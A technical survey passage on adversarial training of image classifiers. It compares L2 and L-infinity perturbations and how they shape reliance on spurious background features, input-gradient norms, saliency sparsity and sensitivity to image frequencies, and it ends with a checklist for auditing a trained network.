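The limit of the spurious share follows from the population loss. Just before the radius becomes large enough to set all weights to zero, L2 training makes each weight proportional to the feature's covariance with the output. At η = 0.5, these covariances are 1.8 for core features and 1.10 for spurious ones, so the spurious share approaches 36%. L1 training penalizes only the largest absolute weight, which favours equal weights on all useful features. The spurious share then approaches 60%, because three of the five features are spurious. Moayeri and colleagues found the same pattern with other numbers of features.

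L-infinity training can also make a model rely on spurious features if they have a larger scale. Multiplying a feature by ten makes a perturbation of fixed size ten times smaller relative to it. When Moayeri and colleagues scaled up the spurious features, models trained with L-infinity perturbations began to use them, and used them more at larger perturbation radii.

In this model, a larger scale is necessary but not sufficient for L-infinity training to use the spurious features. By symmetry, training ignores them exactly when their covariance with the output is no larger than that of the core features, whatever the radius. To be used, they must therefore have a scale more than 1.64 times that of the core features at η = 0.5, and more than 2.85 times at η = 0.25.

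Moayeri and colleagues next trained one model on all five features and another on the core features alone, with η = 0.25. They then broke the correlations by adding random noise to the coefficients that generate the spurious features. For the L-infinity case, they set the spurious scale to 3, just above the threshold. Either model could have the lower error before this shift, but the model trained on all five features was consistently more vulnerable afterward.

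The analysis assumes that core and spurious features occupy separate parts of the input, which is plausible for an object and its background but not for an object's shape and colour. The analysis also uses the adversarial training objective with unlimited data, so it leaves out errors from a finite sample.

### When L-infinity training reduces spurious reliance

In the five-feature model, ordinary training already gives spurious features no weight, so adversarial training cannot reduce reliance on them. In real data, core features are often noisy, so an ordinarily trained model also uses spurious features to improve its predictions. In *On the Effects of Adversarial Perturbations on Distribution Robustness*, Wang, Pan and Wang (2026) study this case and find that L-infinity perturbations can help.

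Wang and colleagues use data with labels of +1 and −1. The core feature is Gaussian with mean equal to the label times μ_1. The spurious feature is Gaussian with mean equal to the label times μ_2 with probability ζ, and the negative of that value otherwise. To simplify the mathematics, they fit a classifier to clean data, perturb the data against it, and fit a second classifier to the perturbed data. They compare the two classifiers on test data in which the spurious feature is uninformative.

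L2 perturbations lowered test accuracy, consistent with the earlier results. L-infinity perturbations often raised accuracy when ζ was moderate. When ζ was high, they raised it only if the core feature separated the classes better than the spurious one.

The core feature has an average of μ_1 in the direction of the correct label, and the spurious feature has an average of (2ζ − 1)μ_2. An L-infinity perturbation subtracts ε from both, which reduces the smaller average by a larger proportion. A least-squares classifier therefore shifts towards the core feature whenever (2ζ − 1)μ_2 is below μ_1. This holds when μ_2 is less than 5 times μ_1 at ζ = 0.6, but only when it is less than 1.11 times μ_1 at ζ = 0.95.

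An L2 perturbation subtracts from each feature an amount proportional to that feature's weight. The spurious feature sometimes has the wrong sign, so it varies more within each class, and least squares gives it a smaller weight relative to its average. The perturbation therefore removes a smaller fraction of that average, and adversarial training makes the model rely more on the feature.

Wang and colleagues calculated their theoretical results at a radius of 0.01, much smaller than a standard deviation of 1, so the results are better evidence for the direction of the effect than for its practical size. Ordinary adversarial training, with new perturbations at every step, gave matching patterns. All the experiments used linear classifiers on synthetic data with two features. Wang and colleagues correct the linear theory of L-infinity training, but they did not retest the neural networks that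 Moayeri and colleagues studied.

### Backgrounds and adversarially trained ResNets

For those networks, the linear theory predicts that L2 training increases reliance on spurious features fairly consistently, while the effect of L-infinity training depends on the data. Moayeri and colleagues tested 20 publicly available networks trained on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. The networks were ResNet18s and ResNet50s, two sizes of a standard image classifier. Each size included five networks trained at different L2 radii, from 0.25 to 5, and five at different L-infinity radii, from 0.5/255 to 8/255. Two networks with standard training served as baselines.

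The main spurious feature was the background. ImageNet-9 groups some ImageNet classes into nine broad ones and pastes each object onto a new background. One version takes the background from another image of the same class, and the other takes it from a random image. The background gap is the difference in accuracy between the two versions.

Nine of the ten L2-trained networks had a larger background gap than the standard networks, compared with five of the ten L-infinity-trained ones. Random backgrounds reduced accuracy by 18.9% of its original value for the ResNet50 trained at L2 radius 5, and by 9.7% for the standard ResNet50.

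Waterbirds is a dataset of land birds and water birds pasted onto land or water backgrounds. The bird matches the background in 95% of the training images. Moayeri and colleagues kept each network's learned features fixed, trained a new final layer, and measured how much accuracy dropped when bird and background did not match. All ten L2-trained networks had a larger drop than the standard network of the same size, as did six of the ten L-infinity-trained networks.

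Across the two tests, L2 training increased the gap in 19 of 20 comparisons and L-infinity training in 11 of 20. The gaps also grew almost steadily with the radius. These results agree well with the linear theory, but the comparisons are not independent because both tests use the same 20 networks.

Another pair of tests added noise to either the object or the background and compared how much accuracy fell. On RIVAL10, which has ten broad classes, both kinds of adversarial training made networks less sensitive to the object relative to the background. On Salient ImageNet-1M, which has all 1,000 ImageNet classes, only L2 training did so consistently. Moayeri and colleagues suggest that with 1,000 classes, a smaller change is enough to make a background resemble that of a wrong class, so the spurious features have a smaller scale. This explanation fits their theory, but they proposed it after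 seeing the result and did not measure the scales.

Moayeri and colleagues also repeated the tests on six other network designs. For five of these, they tested one L2-trained network each, and all five supported the main findings. The sixth, a wider ResNet50, also supported them under L2 training, but L-infinity training sometimes made it rely on backgrounds less than the standard network did. They acknowledge that their theory does not explain this. The later analysis by Wang and colleagues may explain it, because the standard network already relies on backgrounds.

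### ObjectNet and ImageNet-C

If adversarial training increases reliance on spurious features, it should do the most harm when those correlations no longer hold. Moayeri and colleagues compared two test sets. ImageNet-C applies corruptions such as blur and noise to whole images, which degrades both object and background but preserves the correlation between them. ObjectNet contains photographs that workers took of household objects at home, with unusual backgrounds, rotations and viewpoints.

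Adversarially trained networks are less accurate even on ordinary images, so the researchers divided accuracy on each test set by accuracy on ImageNet. This ratio was roughly constant across the networks for ImageNet-C, but for ObjectNet it was lower for adversarially trained networks than for standard ones.

The theory predicts this contrast, but ObjectNet is an imperfect test of it because rotated objects and odd camera angles change how the objects themselves look, as well as the backgrounds. A network could do badly on ObjectNet because it recognizes objects from fewer angles, even if it doesn't rely more on backgrounds.

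Dividing by ImageNet accuracy removes the effect of general accuracy only if the two accuracies are normally proportional. If weaker networks lose proportionally more ObjectNet accuracy than ImageNet accuracy regardless of how they were trained, the ratio would fall for adversarially trained networks too.

### Could lower accuracy explain the results?

L2 adversarial training at radius 5 lowers the ResNet50's ImageNet accuracy to 56.1%, from 75.8% with standard training. *Corner Cases* (2025) reports that an earlier study with ImageNet-9 found that more accurate models rely less on backgrounds. Adversarial training might therefore increase background reliance just by making the network worse at recognizing objects, and any other treatment that lowered accuracy as much might do the same.

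The difference between the two norms is harder to explain this way. Moayeri and colleagues point out that the L2 and L-infinity networks come in pairs with similar accuracy:

| Network | L2 radius 5 | L-infinity radius 8/255 |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet18 | 45.6% | 42.1% |
| ResNet50 | 56.1% | 54.5% |

At these radii, the L-infinity networks are slightly less accurate than the L2 networks, but the overall effect was stronger under L2 training. If accuracy alone determined background reliance, the L-infinity networks should rely on backgrounds at least as much, so the norm also seems to matter, consistent with the linear theory.

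That still does not show that the linear model's mechanism is responsible. L2 training may stop the network from using fine details that identify objects, leaving backgrounds as the best remaining evidence. A more direct test would vary the scale of a spurious feature in the training images and check whether L-infinity-trained networks start to use it at a predictable point. It would also compare these networks with standard networks of equal accuracy.

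### Spurious features that improve robustness

If robust models use spurious features because those features are hard to perturb, then adding such a feature to the training data should make even a standard network more robust. Moayeri and colleagues tested this on CIFAR-10 by raising the red channel of images in five classes by 0.25, on a scale from 0 to 1, and the green channel in the other five. They gave a minority of images the opposite colour and varied the size of that minority. They trained the networks without adversarial perturbations and tested them on data with the same correlation.

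Networks trained with a stronger correlation were more accurate, and their advantage was larger under attack, up to four times what it was on clean images. The linear theory accounts for this because a shift of 0.25 is too large for attacks of common sizes to undo. It is about eight times the common L-infinity radius of 8/255, and undoing it in all 1,024 pixels would take an L2 perturbation of about 8, compared with a common test radius of 0.5.

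The same happened with brightness instead of colour, and with the backgrounds in ImageNet-9. There, fine-tuning on images whose backgrounds matched the class improved accuracy, and in nearly all cases it improved accuracy under attack by more. *Do ImageNet-trained models learn shortcuts?* (2025) reports a similar pattern for shortcuts based on image frequencies. Under attack, the four networks it tested did better on classes with such shortcuts than on classes without them.

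These results contradict the general claim that networks are vulnerable to adversarial examples because they rely on spurious correlations. Some spurious features are fragile, but others are more robust than the core features. However, all the robustness tests here kept the correlation intact. Relying on the more robust spurious features would still be a weakness against an attacker who is not limited to a small Lp radius and can replace the background or tint the whole image.

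## Testing the predictions on neural networks

A neural network has no single weight vector, so the comparisons with networks so far have been analogies. For small perturbations, the analogy becomes precise when the gradient of the loss with respect to the input takes the place of the weight vector.

### The input gradient in place of the weights

Let L(x) be a network's loss on one example, as a function of the input, and let g be the gradient of L at x. To first order in the perturbation,

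L(x + Δ) ≈ L(x) + g·Δ

The largest value of g·Δ over perturbations of size at most ε is ε times the dual norm of g, so

maximum over ‖Δ‖_p ≤ ε of L(x + Δ) ≈ L(x) + ε‖g‖_q

Adversarial training with a small radius therefore approximately adds a penalty on the dual norm of the input gradient g. Unlike w, g varies between inputs, so the ratio between robust distances in two norms can vary too.

For a linear classifier, g is a multiple of w, and the approximation replaces the exact loss ℓ(m − ε‖w‖_q) with the tangent to ℓ at m. At a margin of 0.5 with ε‖w‖_q = 0.7, the predicted rise in logistic loss is 0.264, while the true rise is 0.324. For squared error, the approximation keeps the term 2ε|r|‖w‖_q but drops ε²‖w‖_q², so an example that the model fits perfectly incurs no penalty.

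### Where the approximation fails

The approximation error depends on the radius ε and the curvature of the loss. If the dual norm of the gradient's change is at most β per unit of distance, the error is at most βε²/2. Doubling the radius can therefore quadruple the error.

Many networks use ReLU units, which output the larger of their input and zero. Such a network is exactly linear within each of many small regions of input space, called cells. Its outputs deviate from the linear formula only if a perturbation crosses into another cell. The loss, however, is curved even within a cell.

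Gradients can also be a poor guide for the attack, as they were for the MNIST networks that ignored small pixel changes. A related failure is catastrophic overfitting, in which a network trained on single-step attacks learns to resist them but stays vulnerable to multi-step ones. *Catastrophic Overfitting, Entropy Gap and Participation Ratio* (2025) attributes this failure to gradients concentrated in a few input values. Its remedy adapts the norm of the single-step attack to how concentrated the gradient is, which prevented the failure in every configuration tested at a radius of 8/255.

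### Gradient penalties on CIFAR-10

Simon-Gabriel, Ollivier and colleagues (2018) derived the gradient penalty and tested it in *First-order Adversarial Vulnerability of Neural Networks and Input Dimension*. They trained convolutional networks of the same design on CIFAR-10, some with an L1 or L2 penalty on the input gradient and others on images perturbed by L-infinity or L2 attacks. They then attacked the networks with perturbations of up to 0.5% of the pixel range, about a sixth of the commonly used radius of 8/255.

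The gradient penalties and the matching adversarial training gave almost identical curves of accuracy and vulnerability as the regularization strength varied. Training on seven-step attacks gave similar curves, even though the penalties use only the gradient at the original image. Across these methods, the average gradient norm almost completely determined a network's vulnerability. These results are strong evidence for the first-order formula at small radii, but they do not test it at larger ones.

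The average L1 and L2 norms of the gradients were also nearly proportional, with the same ratio for every training method. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues concluded that protecting against attacks in one norm also protects against attacks in others. Duality does not require this ratio to be constant, so the result is an empirical finding about these networks.

They also studied how vulnerability depends on image size. Standard initialization gives each weight of a unit with d inputs a variance proportional to 1/d, so that signals neither grow nor shrink between layers. The entries of the gradient are then about 1/√d in size, so its L1 norm is about √d. The paper proves this scaling for a wide class of ReLU networks at initialization.

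To test the scaling after training, the researchers enlarged CIFAR-10 images from 32 to as many as 256 pixels per side by copying pixels. The average L1 norm still grew linearly with √d. Stronger adversarial training reduced this growth and eventually removed it.

### Networks with several outputs

A classifier with ten classes has ten outputs, each with its own input gradient. Stacking these gradients as rows gives the Jacobian matrix J, and a small perturbation Δ changes the outputs by JΔ. The natural replacement for the dual norm is the operator norm of J, which is the largest size of JΔ over perturbations of size 1. With a single output, the operator norm equals the dual norm of that output's gradient.

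Roth, Kilcher and Hofmann (2019), in *Adversarial Training is a Form of Data-dependent Operator Norm Regularization*, prove that adversarial training is exactly equivalent to penalizing the operator norm of J with strength λε under three strict conditions. The training objective must be the ordinary loss plus λ times the largest change in the outputs, all perturbations must stay in one ReLU cell, and the attack must take very large steps before returning to the allowed set. The theorem covers input and output changes measured in the L1, L2 or L-infinity norm.

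Their experiments on CIFAR-10 used the usual classification loss and perturbations that crossed cell boundaries. They chose the penalty strengths so that the regularized networks had roughly the same accuracy on clean images as the adversarially trained ones:

| Training of a seven-layer network | Clean accuracy |
|---|---|
| Standard | 93.5% |
| L2 attacks, radius 1.75 | 83.6% |
| Penalty on the L2 operator norm of J | 84.6% |
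| L-infinity attacks, radius 8/255 | 82.9% |
| Penalty on the L-infinity operator norm of J | 83.0% |
| Penalty on each layer's weights | 81.5% |

The L2 operator-norm penalty gave the same robustness to attack as L2 adversarial training. The penalty on each layer's weights reduced accuracy more and added little robustness, probably because it also constrains the network far from any data. Adversarial training and the operator-norm penalty both made the network nearly linear around test images, out to about the training radius. The approximation therefore works at larger radii partly because adversarial training produces networks for which it is accurate.

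Roth and colleagues argue that a penalty on the input gradient should not protect well against iterative attacks, because a single gradient is a poor estimate of the direction that J stretches most. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues had found that such penalties worked as well as iterative training, but at a much smaller attack radius.

*Characterizing Model Robustness via Natural Input Gradients* (2024) reports that an image model trained with a gradient penalty had 51.6% accuracy on ImageNet under L-infinity attacks of radius 4/255, compared with 56.1% for the best adversarial training. Training with the penalty took 60% as much computation and used no adversarial images.

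### Perturbing features instead of inputs

For kernel methods the worst-case formula stays exact if the perturbation acts on the transformed features Φ(x), as in the 2025 paper by Ribeiro and colleagues. With changes of up to δ in the norm of the feature space, the worst-case squared error is

(|y − f(x)| + δ‖f‖)²

where ‖f‖ is the norm of the weight vector in that space.

This is an upper bound on the damage from input changes that move Φ(x) by at most δ. With the Gaussian kernel exp(−γ‖x − x′‖₂²), it covers every input change of L2 length up to

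√((1/γ) log(2/(2 − δ²)))

For γ = 1 and δ = 0.1, that length is 0.07. The paper's table has δ instead of δ² by mistake, which would give 0.23.

As in the linear case, the radius δ can be set without knowing the noise level. With δ proportional to 1/√n, the bound on the prediction error is of order σR/√n, where σ is the noise level and R is the norm of the true function. Kernel ridge regression tuned without knowing the noise level has a bound of order (σ² + R²)/√n.

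On the Abalone data, the methods had these R² values:

| Training | No attack | L2 attack, 0.1 | L-infinity attack, 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kernel ridge regression, cross-validated | 0.57 | 0.26 | −0.16 |
| Feature perturbations, default δ | 0.57 | 0.39 | 0.13 |
| Feature perturbations, δ = 0.1 | 0.38 | 0.35 | 0.30 |
| L-infinity input perturbations | 0.57 | 0.27 | −0.11 |

Training on input perturbations barely helped against the attack it was meant to resist. The inner maximization over input perturbations is not concave, and Ribeiro and colleagues suspect that feature perturbations did better because they are easier to optimize. The comparison is therefore weak evidence that feature perturbations are better to train on.

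### Sparse input gradients

L-infinity training of a linear model sets weak weights to zero. If networks behave similarly, the same training should make their input gradients sparse. Researchers had already noticed this sparsity in saliency maps, which show how strongly each pixel affects the output.

In *Explaining the Saliency Map Sparsity of Adversarially-Trained Neural Networks*, Lunk, Garreau and colleagues (2026) offer a theoretical explanation for ReLU networks with one hidden layer and two classes, labelled 0 and 1. Their objective is the sum of the average loss, the average of the largest harmful change in the output from perturbing the input within radius ε, and λ/2 times the sum of the squared weights. If the loss is absolute error and the outputs stay between 0 and 1, minimizing the first two terms is exactly adversarial training. For other losses, the objective is a variant of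 it.

Their Theorem 1 lets the number of examples n and the number of hidden units m grow while ε and λ shrink to zero, with λ/ε approaching a positive constant α. The radius must shrink more slowly than both (log n)^(3/2)/√n and 1/√m. For example, m = n and ε = λ = n^(−1/3) will do. With probability 1, some subsequence of the optimal networks then converges to a function f that minimizes

(average of ‖∇f(x)‖_q over the data) + α[f]

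among all functions with the lowest possible expected loss. Here [f] is the smallest weight penalty with which an infinitely wide network can represent f. For L-infinity attacks the first term is the average L1 norm of the gradient, and for a linear function the whole expression is ‖w‖₁ + α‖w‖₂.

We can see why by subtracting the lowest possible loss from the objective and dividing by the radius ε. Any fixed excess loss then grows without limit as ε shrinks, which rules out every function that doesn't minimize the loss. The remaining terms determine which of the minimizers is selected. The radius can't shrink too fast, because dividing by ε also magnifies the sampling error.

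The theorem assumes that:

- the loss changes at a bounded rate with the output, and constant classifiers are worse than the best one;
- each class has a continuous density, and their sum is positive everywhere in the input region;
- some function that an infinitely wide network can represent, with finite [f], attains the lowest expected loss.

Under these assumptions, the penalty has little effect on which optimal function is selected. Under the logistic loss, the optimal function is unique because the loss is strictly convex and there are data everywhere. Under absolute error, an optimal function must equal 1 where label 1 is more likely and 0 where label 0 is more likely. The functions in the theorem are continuous, so they can do this only if the two regions are separated by a zone where both labels are equally likely. The theorem therefore describes how adversarial training selects among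 equally optimal functions as the radius approaches zero. It does not show that a network trained at a fixed radius has sparse gradients, or how sparse they would be.

*Revisiting Adversarial Risk* (Suggala, Prasad and colleagues, 2019) showed that adversarial training with a fixed radius ε can still yield the most accurate classifier possible if the best decision almost never changes within ε of an input.

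The experiments give more direct evidence. Lunk and colleagues measured Hoyer sparsity,

(√d − ‖g‖₁/‖g‖₂)/(√d − 1)

which is 0 when all entries have the same absolute value and 1 when only one is nonzero. Rescaling the gradient doesn't change it. For networks with one hidden layer that distinguish frogs from ships in CIFAR-10, it was 0.12 after standard training, 0.20 after L-infinity training and 0.22 with the paper's own objective.

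L-infinity training made the gradients only slightly sparser. With 3,072 input values, these figures mean that ‖g‖₁/‖g‖₂ fell from about 49 to 45, whereas a gradient with a single nonzero entry would have a ratio of 1. A vector of independent Gaussian entries has a Hoyer sparsity of about 0.21, so the trained gradients were no sparser than Gaussian noise. A 9% change in the ratio would be easy to miss in a plot of one norm against the other, which may be why Simon-Gabriel and colleagues saw the same ratio for every method.

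In deeper networks, the Hoyer sparsity of the gradients also rose with the L-infinity radius, both for ResNet18s on CIFAR-10 and for ResNet50s on ImageNet. Very few gradient entries were exactly zero, but most were extremely small. L2 training of the ResNet18s lowered the L1 norm of the gradients, but their Hoyer sparsity fell slightly as the L2 radius grew. The linear theory predicts this difference between L-infinity and L2 training.

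### Image frequencies

A Fourier transform writes an image as a sum of waves. Low frequencies describe broad changes in brightness, and high frequencies describe fine detail. With suitable scaling, the transform is a rotation, so it preserves L2 norms. If image statistics are the same at every position, the waves are also the principal directions of the data. L2 training shrinks a linear model's weights least along high-variance directions, and natural images vary most at low frequencies, so the model should remain sensitive to low frequencies. Applying this prediction to neural networks is an inference from the linear model. The prediction is also specific to L2 training, because the transform does not preserve a bound on each pixel.

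Yin, Gontijo Lopes and colleagues (2019), in *A Fourier Perspective on Model Robustness in Computer Vision*, tested the frequency pattern without deriving it from a linear model. They compared networks trained normally, with added Gaussian noise, and adversarially. The noise-trained network is a useful test of the L2 prediction because, in linear regression, adding independent noise of variance s² to every feature is on average the same as ridge regression with λ = s².

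They added single waves of fixed L2 norm to CIFAR-10 images. The standard network was highly sensitive to all but the lowest frequencies. The other two were much more robust at high frequencies and somewhat less robust at the lowest ones. They also measured accuracy on CIFAR-10-C, which applies corruptions at five levels of severity:

| Test images | Standard | Gaussian noise | Adversarial |
|---|---|---|---|
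| Clean | 96.3% | 93.7% | 87.3% |
| Shot noise | 67.7% | 92.3% | 82.8% |
| Impulse noise | 54.3% | 83.1% | 68.8% |
| Gaussian blur | 72.7% | 79.1% | 82.1% |
| Fog | 90.0% | 71.9% | 72.6% |
| Reduced contrast | 82.3% | 57.0% | 77.0% |

Noise and blur mostly change high frequencies, whereas fog and contrast mostly change low ones. The noise-trained network's results match the prediction in every row. The adversarially trained network's results match it for fog, which lowered accuracy by 14.6 points relative to clean images, compared with 6.3 for the standard network. They don't match it for contrast, which lowered the adversarially trained network's accuracy by 10.3 points and the standard network's by 14.0.

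Frequency content alone does not determine robustness either. Yin and colleagues trained a network on random noise with the same average spectrum as fog. The network became more robust to individual low-frequency waves, but its accuracy on the heaviest fog fell from 74% to 46%.

Newer tests mostly confirm that adversarial training moves vulnerability towards low frequencies. In *Intriguing Frequency Interpretation of Adversarial Robustness for CNNs and ViTs*, Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025) filtered high frequencies out of attacked and clean CIFAR-10 images. The low-frequency part of the attack did almost no harm to standard convolutional networks, but the low and middle frequencies were enough to harm L-infinity-trained ones. They also harmed vision transformers that had no adversarial training, so the architecture matters as well.

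The contrast between training methods seems smaller on ImageNet. *Expanding the Role of Diffusion Models for Robust Classifier Training* (2026) found that attacks on a standard vision transformer used high frequencies less than attacks on a standard CIFAR-10 model did. The attacks on the standard transformer still used middle frequencies more than attacks on an adversarially trained transformer did.

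Conversely, reliance on low frequencies does not imply robustness. *Dissociating spatial frequency reliance from adversarial robustness advantages* (2026) reports that networks biased towards low frequencies became only modestly more robust, even though their frequency reliance shifted much more than that of networks trained with guidance from brain data. A linear model that relies on low frequencies can also lack robustness, because its robustness depends on the size of all its weights, including the low-frequency ones.

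A test at one large attack radius can miss a difference in sensitivity between frequencies, because both low- and high-frequency attacks are already strong enough to succeed. *Contrastive Spectral Rectification* (2026) found that low-frequency attacks on CLIP, a model that matches images to text, needed a radius of 16/255 to do as much damage as high-frequency attacks at 2/255. *Same Answer, Different Representations* (2026) found that, at a single radius of 8/255, attacks on vision-language models succeeded 79% of the time at low frequencies and 82% at high ones.

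### Checking a trained network

These results suggest a short check for an image classifier, ideally alongside a standard network of the same design:

1. **Measure input gradients.** Compute the L1, L2 and L-infinity norms of the loss gradient on held-out images. Training images can mislead: Simon-Gabriel and colleagues saw gradient norms fall on them during training while rising on test images. The ratio ‖g‖₁/‖g‖₂ estimates how L2 and L-infinity robustness compare.
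2. **Attack in other norms.** Run an iterative attack at several radii, in the training norm and in at least one other. Compare the rise in loss with ε‖g‖_q. A much larger rise indicates curvature. If an attack that uses no gradients does more damage than the iterative one, the gradients are misleading.
3. **Perturb one frequency band at a time.** Add noise of equal L2 norm in each band, as *Contrast Sensitivity in Multimodal Large Language Models* (2025) did, and record the loss of accuracy relative to clean images. For a cheaper estimate, take the Fourier transform of the input gradient, a measure proposed by Krishnamachari, Ng and Foo (2023), in *Fourier Sensitivity and Regularization of Computer Vision Models*. Random noise understates the worst case, so also run attacks confined to each band, starting from a small radius.
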